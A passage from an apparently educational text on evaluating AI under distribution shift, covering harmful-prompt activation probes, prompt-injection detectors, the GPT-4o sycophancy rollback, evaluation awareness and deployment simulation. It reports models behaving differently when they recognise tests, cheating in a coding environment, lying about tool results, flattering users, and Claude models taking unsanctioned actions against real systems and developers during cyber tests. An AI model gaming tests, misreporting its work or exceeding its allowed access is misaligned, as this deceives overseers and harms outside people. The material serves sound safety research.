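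A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer of its network, it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand long. These numbers are the model's activations, and an activation probe is a small classifier that uses them as input. Let xⱼ be the list for token j, and let w be a list of weights learned from labelled prompts. For a message of n tokens, a simple linear probe computes

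score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

and flags the message if the score is above a threshold. Other linear probes use only the message's last token.

Probes add little computation because they use activations that the language model already computes to answer the request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that checking every request with a second, equally capable language model could double the cost of the service. Their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model check, and helped Google DeepMind develop the probes now running in Gemini. A developer can also combine the two methods by sending a request to a language model only when the probe's score is inconclusive.

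### Why a random split flatters a probe

Harmful and harmless prompts usually come from different datasets, each with its own style. For example, the Enron dataset consists of office emails, all labelled harmless, while AdvBench consists of short harmful requests. A random split puts prompts from every dataset in both the training and test data, so a probe can score well by relying on style, such as by treating text that resembles an office email as harmless.

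*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets totalling 105,000 prompts. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could label any prompt from these eleven by recognising its dataset. A classifier trained to identify which dataset a prompt came from was right 89.1% of the time using raw activations and 96.6% using a larger set of features derived from them.

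This shows that the shortcut was available, but not that the probes depended on it. When Fomin disabled 14 features that looked like shortcuts, AUROC on unseen datasets changed by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset lowered average accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one dataset and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that information about style partly overlaps with information about intent. None of the seven remedies tested nearly closed the gap between familiar and unseen datasets.

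### Holding out one dataset at a time

Leave-one-dataset-out testing measures that gap as follows:

1. Collect several datasets and label every prompt as harmful or harmless.
2. Set one dataset aside and train the classifier on all the others.
3. Test the classifier on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat with each of the other datasets, training a new classifier every time.
5. Compare the results with those from a random split.

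In Fomin's tests on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 with a random split and 0.912 on held-out datasets. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

*Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, September 2026) applied the method to 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts. Its linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on a random split. The table shows how five probe designs performed on the held-out datasets.

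| Probe | Activations used | Mean AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Last token | 0.814 | 77.5% |
| Averaged linear | Last 16 tokens | 0.863 | 80.0% |
| Small neural network | All tokens, averaged | 0.844 | 79.8% |
| Attention | All tokens, with learned weights | 0.918 | 81.0% |
| MultiMax | The highest-scoring tokens | 0.879 | 82.1% |

Even the best mean AUROC, 0.918, is 0.08 below 0.998, and the linear probe's drop was more than twice that. The AUROC figures cover only the seven datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts. For the other 22, the only available measure is the share of prompts a probe classifies correctly at a fixed threshold of 0.5.

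Accuracy depended more on the held-out dataset than on the probe design. Average accuracy differed by less than five points between designs, but each design's accuracy had a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points across datasets. Each of the five designs passed at least 99.5% of the harmless instructions in the Alpaca dataset, but wrongly flagged at least 97% of the prompts in APIGen-MT, a dataset of harmless conversations in which an assistant uses software tools.

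The probe's design did matter on some datasets, but which design did better varied. On xLAM, another set of harmless tool-use prompts, the linear probe was right 7.3% of the time and MultiMax 99.9%. On InjecAgent, which contains malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, the linear probe caught every case and MultiMax only 6.6%. A developer whose product uses tools could not choose between these probes based on their average accuracy.

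An AUROC of 0.918 can also overstate a probe's usefulness. David and colleagues reset the threshold for each of the seven mixed datasets so that 1% of harmless prompts triggered an alarm. On average, the attention probe then caught 46% of harmful prompts and the linear probe caught 39%, whereas the linear probe had caught 97% with a random split.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still be too easy if the datasets resemble one another. David and colleagues list the same online source for two of their sets of Python exercises, so holding out one probably left very similar prompts in the training data. All five designs scored at least 99% on both sets.

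Some changes of source reduce performance less. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes probes trained and tested on different kinds of cyber-misuse conversation, for example with simulated tools in training and working ones in the test. Changing the type of request or the model that produced the conversations lowered a version of AUROC by at most 0.012 in five of six comparisons. In the worst case, the score fell from 0.926 to 0.897. These conversations all concerned the same type of misuse, so the shifts were probably smaller than those between the 29 datasets.

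### Training data at increasing distances

When 28 datasets remain in training, some may resemble the one held out. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (Stacey, Orgad and colleagues, April 2026) introduced ProbeDrift, which includes harder tests. It trains probes on five collections of equal size, most of them increasingly unlike the test data. These probes predict whether a language model's answer is correct, so the results are only indirect evidence about detecting harmful requests.

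The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on short answers. A score of 1 means the probe ranks answers by reliability as well as possible, and 0 means it does no better than chance. The last column is for a probe that uses attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones.

| Training data | Middle layer | Last layer | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test dataset's own training data | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
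| A range of other datasets, some for the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| One other dataset for the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.24 |
| Several datasets for a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.16 |
| One dataset for a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

The middle-layer and attention-weight probes, like the fifty image classifiers, scored the same on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. The middle-layer probe did better when trained on several datasets for a different task than when trained on one dataset for the same task as the test. This suggests that variety in the training data can matter as much as similarity to the test data.

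A method that needs no training, using the probability the language model assigned to its own answer, scored 0.57 in every row and beat all three probes except on familiar data. On long answers, this method did no better than chance, and the middle-layer probe fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.03 with a range of other datasets. Part of that drop may come from the automatic measure of correctness, since the probe fell only from 0.33 to 0.14 when Stacey and colleagues had a language model judge the answers instead.

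### Ordinary typing errors

A probe can also miss harmful requests of a familiar kind when they contain typing errors. David and colleagues added an average of 3.3 small errors to each prompt, such as a mistyped letter, a wrong capital or a missing full stop. The linear probe's AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of harmful prompts the probe caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, even with the threshold reset for the altered prompts. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can stay high even when detection drops sharply at the strict thresholds developers need.

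Typing errors rarely confused the language models themselves. When asked for the capital of "Crance", one model answered that the user probably meant France and that the capital is Paris. The linear probe is more fragile because it uses only the last token, and an error most affects the activations of nearby tokens. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of the effect remains. David and colleagues therefore added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, trained the probe on the last token of that text, and removed the text before the model answered. With this change, the probe caught 98.7% of harmful prompts with typing errors. Probes that used the whole message lost at most half a point without the added text.

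Updating the language model could also shift the activations that a safety classifier receives. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated this in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* by changing the activations slightly, which rotated the activation vector by only about one degree. AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, but average confidence fell by only 14%, which would make the failure hard to notice. The drop in AUROC is surprisingly large, because typing errors in David and colleagues' examples rotated the vector by more than 30 degrees and did far less damage. Tests on real model updates would show whether such small changes are a practical problem.

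### A good ranking with a bad threshold

A probe may rank prompts perfectly within a new source and still be useless there at its original threshold if all its scores have shifted. Suppose a developer uses the familiar source below to set a threshold of 0.5.

| Source | Scores of harmless prompts | Scores of harmful prompts | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 1.0 | 0 of 3 |
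| New | 0.65, 0.75, 0.85 | 0.90, 0.95, 0.99 | 1.0 | 3 of 3 |

Within each source, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, but the probe flags everything from the new source. Raising the threshold to 0.87 would fix this but miss every harmful prompt from the familiar source. If the new source's scores had shifted down instead, the probe could have flagged nothing from it, including the harmful prompts.

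Combining the two sources before calculating AUROC reveals the problem, because the harmful prompt then has the higher score in only 30 of the 36 possible pairs, giving an AUROC of 0.83. Similarly, in the 29-dataset study, the attention probe's mean AUROC was 0.918, but its AUROC over the combined predictions was 0.810.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how often safety classifiers raised false alarms on real users' prompts. They set each threshold so that 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions would trigger an alarm. With linear probes on four language models, the false-alarm rate was 12% to 20% on one collection of real chatbot prompts and 15% to 26% on another. With only 200 curated prompts for setting each threshold, chance could push the rate above 5%, but rarely above about 9%. The rates were higher partly because the probes had been trained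 on prompts from the same curated source and so gave the curated prompts unusually low scores, which lowered the thresholds.

Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought false alarms back to 5% or less, but the average share of attacks caught fell from 77–95% to 40–71%. The earlier detection rates had depended on a threshold too low for real users. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a similar failure for a probe monitoring an AI agent, where a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7%. Because most requests are harmless, even a modest rise in the false-alarm rate can make false alarms far outnumber correct ones, as with the hospital sepsis alerts.

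### Harmless prompts that no threshold can separate

Resetting the threshold does not help if harmless prompts score as high as attacks. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, September 2026) tests for this with detectors that use a prompt's text instead of activations. The detectors look for prompt injection, which is text meant to override a language model's instructions. The benchmark includes 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mention topics such as security or system instructions.

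The best detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 score of 0.988 on a held-out test. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detector wrongly flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of the benchmark's 872 difficult harmless prompts. Those 872 were chosen to be difficult, so 31% is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate in everyday use. Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the 31%, since two people checked 200 of the difficult prompts and agreed on 199 of them about whether the prompt was harmless.

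Shire and Kim trained each of two neural detectors with five random seeds and tried every threshold from 0 to 1. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of the 872 prompts. The best detector still flagged an average of 23%. In one of its runs, 32% of all the difficult harmless prompts, including some that the researchers wrote, scored at least 0.9 and 63% scored at most 0.1, so moving the threshold between those two values changes few results.

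Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts the researchers had written, but not on prompts from public collections. A team that tested only on its own prompts would have missed the remaining false alarms.

The type of error also depends on the subject. One smaller detector flagged an average of 25% of harmless legal texts, with large differences between seeds, but caught nearly all attacks phrased in legal language. On programming text, it flagged 3% of harmless examples and caught 44% of attacks. Its overall F1 score of 0.89 across four subjects does not show either problem.

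### Long inputs to Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built their tests around differences they expected between training and use. They trained most of their cyber-misuse probes on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations. The harmless training prompts included ordinary requests to one Google product, and one test used coding requests to another. Other tests used harmless security questions, conversations that gradually turned harmful, and inputs far longer than any in training. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code.

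The earlier designs failed on the long inputs because averaging dilutes a short harmful passage. Suppose each harmful token scores +10, each harmless token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. A prompt with 20 harmful and 10 harmless tokens has an average score of (200 − 10)/30 = 6.3, so the probe flags it. If the same 20 tokens appear among a million harmless ones, the average is almost −1 and the probe misses them.

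An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem important, but this may not be enough. If each harmful token has 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, 20 harmful tokens among a million harmless ones still have only about 2% of the total weight, and the weighted average is about −0.8.

The new design computes a weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest result. In the example, a run of ten harmful tokens scores +10 however long the rest of the input is. The table compares this design with the earlier ones and with an attention probe whose training data also included long inputs.

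| Test inputs | Linear | Attention | New design | Attention, trained on long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmful inputs missed* | | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 9.4% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 29.3% |
| Long inputs | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| *Harmless inputs flagged* | | | | |
| Short coding requests | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Short security questions | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
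| Conversations about security | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 4.9% |
| Long inputs | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The new design recovered almost all the detection lost on long inputs without training on them. Training on long inputs worked slightly better but cost 22 times as much. Neither approach solved the problem of conversations that gradually turn harmful, even though the training data included such conversations.

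Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely on longer harmless inputs, because they have more chances to produce one high score by accident. If one run of tokens in a million exceeded the threshold and the runs were independent, a harmless input of 900,000 tokens would trigger a false alarm 59% of the time. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens flagged all of the long harmful inputs but also 82% of the long harmless ones. On a test with only harmful long inputs, this probe would have ranked above the new design.

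The improvement looks smaller in a single summary score. Kramár and colleagues combined all their tests into a weighted error that counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack. The new design's weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 3.5% for the attention probe, even though misses on long inputs had fallen by 85 percentage points. The weighted error also covers deliberate attempts to evade detection, which remained a problem for every method tested.

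## Chatbots and agents that behave differently in tests and in use

The prompts a company uses to test a chatbot before release differ from the conversations people later have with it. This distribution shift can hide serious faults. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that had done well in tests and user trials, but withdrew it within days because it flattered users. Unlike image classifiers, newer language models can also often recognise when they are being tested, and they sometimes act differently as a result.

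### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Friday, 25 April 2025. By Sunday, its staff could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On Sunday night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

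The company had three relevant kinds of evidence before the release.

| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Approval does not show that an answer is good for the user |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and some worried more about tone and style |

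The offline tests did not check for sycophancy, a fault OpenAI already knew about. Its written rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

The user trial's main weakness was probably its measurements rather than unrepresentative inputs, since it involved real people and real conversations. The measurements included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a reward based on such ratings to the model's training. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well in the trial whether or not its answers had improved. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. That was an early assessment, and neither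 account measures how much each change contributed.

OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the expert testers' unease because it gave more weight to the favourable numbers. The tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI later called its decision "the wrong call".

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even when the evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. The sycophancy tests should help catch the same fault again, and letting expert judgement block a launch could also catch faults that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI did not say how serious the experts' concerns would have to be to block a launch.

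### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Nothing in either account suggests that GPT-4o recognised that it was being tested. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* uses "eval-deployment mismatch" for a test that does not accurately model the real job, so that a model may behave differently on the job even if it mistook the test for real work. Evaluation awareness is a separate problem, in which a model recognises that it is being tested and may change its behaviour.

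*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used three measures of evaluation awareness on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For evaluation detection, a separate copy of the model read each transcript and decided whether it came from a test or from real use. For stated awareness, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). Another monitor looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how somebody will check or grade the work.

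| Source of transcripts | Detector says "test" | States that it is in an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against instructions) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed scoring rule) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a maths competition | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

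The detector works like the domain classifiers used to warn of data shift, and its success shows that these tests differ visibly from real use. It relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

The AIME results show why the measures need separate names. The detector identified nearly every transcript as a test when asked, but the model hardly ever reasoned about grading while solving the problems. The 26.8% figure comes mostly from one of the fifteen tests it pools. That test, which concerned the sabotage of a safety evaluation, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 transcripts and had a rate of 43.7%. The combined rate for the other fourteen was below 2%.

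Earlier work measured test detection across more models. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a 2025 study by Needham and others, which gave nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. Half the transcripts came from tests and half from real use, and they covered both chatbots and agents. The researchers asked about each transcript in five wordings, since a model's answer can depend on the phrasing.

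Stated awareness of being tested has risen quickly. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, gives rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

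The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. It warns that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is being evaluated, so the 96% is not comparable with the 20.6% or the 26.8%.

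In its own account the same week, OpenAI reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The article adds that inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from simulated tools can reveal a test to the model.

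### When recognising a test changes the result

Recognition distorts a test only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it takes for real use and 1% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 90% of the test items, the test measures

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%.

If the model also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its rate in use is

0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 5% = 4.8%,

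more than three times the measured rate. But if the model misbehaves in 5% of cases whatever it believes, the test measures 5% even when the model recognises every item.

Counting how often models say they are being tested cannot distinguish these situations, and it misses models that react to a test without mentioning it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* uses activation probes to study that case, after finding almost no stated awareness in most of the openly available models it tested. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also examines its models' internal activity. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a judge scores each test transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects awareness of the test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, and Claude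 Opus 5.5 did so on 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic does not report whether awareness made the model look safer, or by how much.

Testers can measure the effect by running the same task with and without a statement that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a programming environment that offers an easy way to cheat, adding one line to say that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, whereas Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covers one environment, and peralice chose the added line because it had looked the most informative in earlier experiments.

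What a test appears to measure may affect a model's behavior more than the fact that it is a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling the models that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct objective or a wrong one shifted success rates substantially, in opposite directions. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar distinction in Qwen3-32B, an open model. When its reasoning described a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it described the prompt as a test of its boundaries.

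Evaluation awareness may make models look either safer than they are, as is often assumed, or less safe. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour. But Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real use.

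An incident in AISI's tests gives another reason to doubt a simple link between awareness and good behaviour. AISI tests models' hacking abilities with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, as its *Incident Report* explains. In July 2026, it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project and tried to persuade its maintainer to help. AISI knows of no resulting harm. The model had reasoned that the website hosting the project was probably real, but apparently treated the developers as part of the test, iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports.

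In the passage Willison quotes, AISI says it is unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If Mythos 5 thought the developers were part of the test, that may have made the attack more likely, because attacking invented developers would harm nobody.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, including suppressing awareness, limiting what models learn about tests during training, and making tests more like real use. OpenAI has taken the last approach furthest with a method it calls deployment simulation. It works as follows:

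1. Collect recent conversations with the current model from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and automatically remove account identifiers and identifying information.
2. Pick user messages at random. For each, keep the conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use automated tools to search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then have a language model grade every reply for each known kind.
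5. After release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The new model receives real users' messages, so most signs of an ordinary test are absent. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations with GPT-5.2, the detector classed 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of conversations from the model's actual use. The model also said it was being tested, and engaged in metagaming, about as rarely as in real use.

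Privacy rules and technical limits exclude business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, which makes the sample less representative. Each replay also covers only one reply, and the earlier replies come from the old model, so a fault that builds up over many messages might not appear. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating several messages did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

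### Predicted and observed rates

Williams and colleagues used this method to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways. The table shows rates for seven of them, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Predicted for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
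| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Producing hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting known falsehoods as facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The method predicted that the rate of this behaviour would fall to 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, but it rose to about 21 times the predicted rate. Sampling chance cannot explain an error this large, because the replay used about 200,000 conversations, which would contain around 70 cases at the true rate and only about three at the predicted rate. The method also missed the rise in emotional reliance, which is probably the listed behaviour most like GPT-4o's fault.

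Most predictions were much closer, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across this release and two earlier ones, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The replay also did better than OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which had caused earlier models to misbehave. For the 13 types of prohibited content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

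A simpler method is to assume that each rate will stay as it was for the previous model. The replay was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the replay, because selecting behaviours this way guarantees that an assumption of no change is wrong by at least that factor. A company most needs to know about large changes before a release, but it cannot tell in advance which behaviours will change.

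Williams and colleagues made some of their predictions after release. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, then improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out and registered a new set in April, before looking at the observed rates. They later corrected two errors in the comparison figures, and both corrections made the method look worse.

To find the source of the remaining errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because the users' questions were the same, any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation or from chance. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without its faults, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for OpenAI, since fixing software is easier than predicting what users will ask.

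Tools are the hardest part to simulate, because an unreleased agent might damage live systems and the files it needs may have changed. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. When a detector compared real and simulated runs, it initially picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulating model had access to the original run, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services. A detector that couldn't distinguish the runs would be expected to score 50%, though a stronger detector might still find differences.

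Outside researchers lack access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can replay public ones. Estimates from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less, which is useful for an auditor but far from reliable.

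### A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations

Even a perfect simulation can miss rare failures because the sample contains too few of them. Let p be the chance of a failure in one conversation and n the number of conversations. If failures are independent,

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np).

For p = 1/100,000, this gives the following results.

| Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least ten |
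|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | almost 0% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | almost 0% |
| 200,000 | 2 | 86% | 0.005% |
| 700,000 | 7 | 99.9% | 17% |
| 2,000,000 | 20 | almost 100% | 99.5% |

The last column matters because one odd reply among hundreds of thousands is easy to overlook. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would reliably find a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at least ten times, and they wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new kinds. In the roughly 700,000 conversations they examined after GPT-5.4's release, they could therefore reliably find only behaviours more common than about 1 in 35,000, which rules out one that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. By the same rule, replaying 200,000 conversations before release could reliably reveal only new behaviours more common than 1 in 10,000.

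According to OpenAI's summary, the method can measure behaviours that occur at least once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. A team might detect such a behaviour, but would learn little about its rate.

If a test of n conversations finds no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, the 95% upper limit. For example, 100,000 conversations without a failure are compatible with a rate of 1 in 33,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a team needs about 300,000 conversations without a failure. Measuring a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within 20% takes about 10 million conversations, because the margin of error depends on the number of failures found, and that precision requires about 100.

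Small failure rates still matter for a widely used product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had held one conversation a week, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 conversations would have meant 5,000 failures a week.

Grading errors can also inflate the measured rate of rare failures. If ten of a million conversations contain real failures, a grader that catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the others will produce about 100 false alarms. Only about one flag in eleven is then correct, so people have to check the flagged conversations before trusting the measured failure rate.

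A search can also miss the conversations that contain the failure. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests that might have involved internet access, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The AI agent it used for the search had missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff came across these in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluation group, and found a fourth incident in them.

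Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rare failures by oversampling the conversations most likely to cause them, then correcting the estimate accordingly. Suppose 1% of conversations concern one risky subject and account for 90% of failures. If the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, the rate within that subject is 0.9 × 0.00001 / 0.01 = 0.0009, or about 1 in 1,100. A replay of 10,000 such conversations would contain about nine failures, compared with 0.1 in a random sample of the same size. But the team has to know which subject is risky, and the other 10% of failures remain as hard to find. If a new model can use a tool that the old one lacked, the old conversations may contain no request that would trigger the failure.

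## How to build an evaluation that raises an alarm

In several of these cases, the evidence of failure existed before anyone looked for it. The held-out test for the imaginary bird classifier contained about 500 photographs that the classifier always got wrong, and hospitals already had the records they needed to count missed sepsis patients. To turn this evidence into an alarm, a team has to decide in advance what to measure, which score is too low and who must respond. It also has to check its evaluation harness, because a software bug can hide the model's failures on the test items.

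### From a requirement to a list of tests

Suppose a company uses a model to read the total from scanned invoices in 20 countries. Its team starts with a requirement that a test could show the model doesn't meet, such as "the model reads at least 90% of totals correctly in every country". When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it had a written rule against sycophancy but no release test that measured it. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to start by defining exactly what they are measuring and stating what the definition leaves out.

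Next, the team lists the ways in which future invoices will probably differ from the training data, and chooses a test for each.

| Expected change | Test | Case that motivates it |
|---|---|---|
| New scanner | Rescan old invoices on the new machine | Retinal models that differed on an unfamiliar camera |
| New country | Train without one country, then test on it | Safety probes that did worse on held-out datasets |
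| New layout | Move only the total to another part of the page | Robots that reached for an object's old position |
| Longer documents | Add pages without changing the total | Probes that missed harmful passages in long inputs |
| New mix of countries | Score each country separately | The bird classifier's 95% average |
| New customers | Test on a sample of recent real invoices | The GPT-4o update |

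Most tests should change only one thing, so that a drop in the score has one likely cause. A few should combine changes, because OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy, did worse on pairs of changes than its results on single changes predicted.

Scoring each slice of the data separately matters even when nobody suspects a shortcut. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and found that one subject can dominate the overall score. In ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, biology outweighs physics, chemistry and geography. They propose also reporting "harmony", which measures how evenly a model performs across subjects on a scale from 0 to 1.

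Harmony would make a poor alarm, because small slices barely affect it. If nine slices each hold 11% of the items and a tenth slice holds 1%, a drop in the tenth slice's accuracy from 90% to zero lowers harmony only from 0.97 to 0.95. An alarm on the lowest slice score would be much more sensitive.

Any list of slices drawn up in advance will miss some on which the model performs badly. An automatic search for hidden subsets takes hundreds of trained models, but a small team can read through the model's mistakes and turn any pattern they find into a new slice. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) describe this kind of manual review as the most important part of evaluation and say that teams often skip it in favour of ready-made metrics.

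### How many items each slice needs

The company wants to know if accuracy falls from p₀ = 90% to p₁ = 85%. The number of test items it needs is about

n = [(z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]².

Here z_α depends on the false-alarm rate and z_β on the power, which is the chance of detecting a real fall. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842, so

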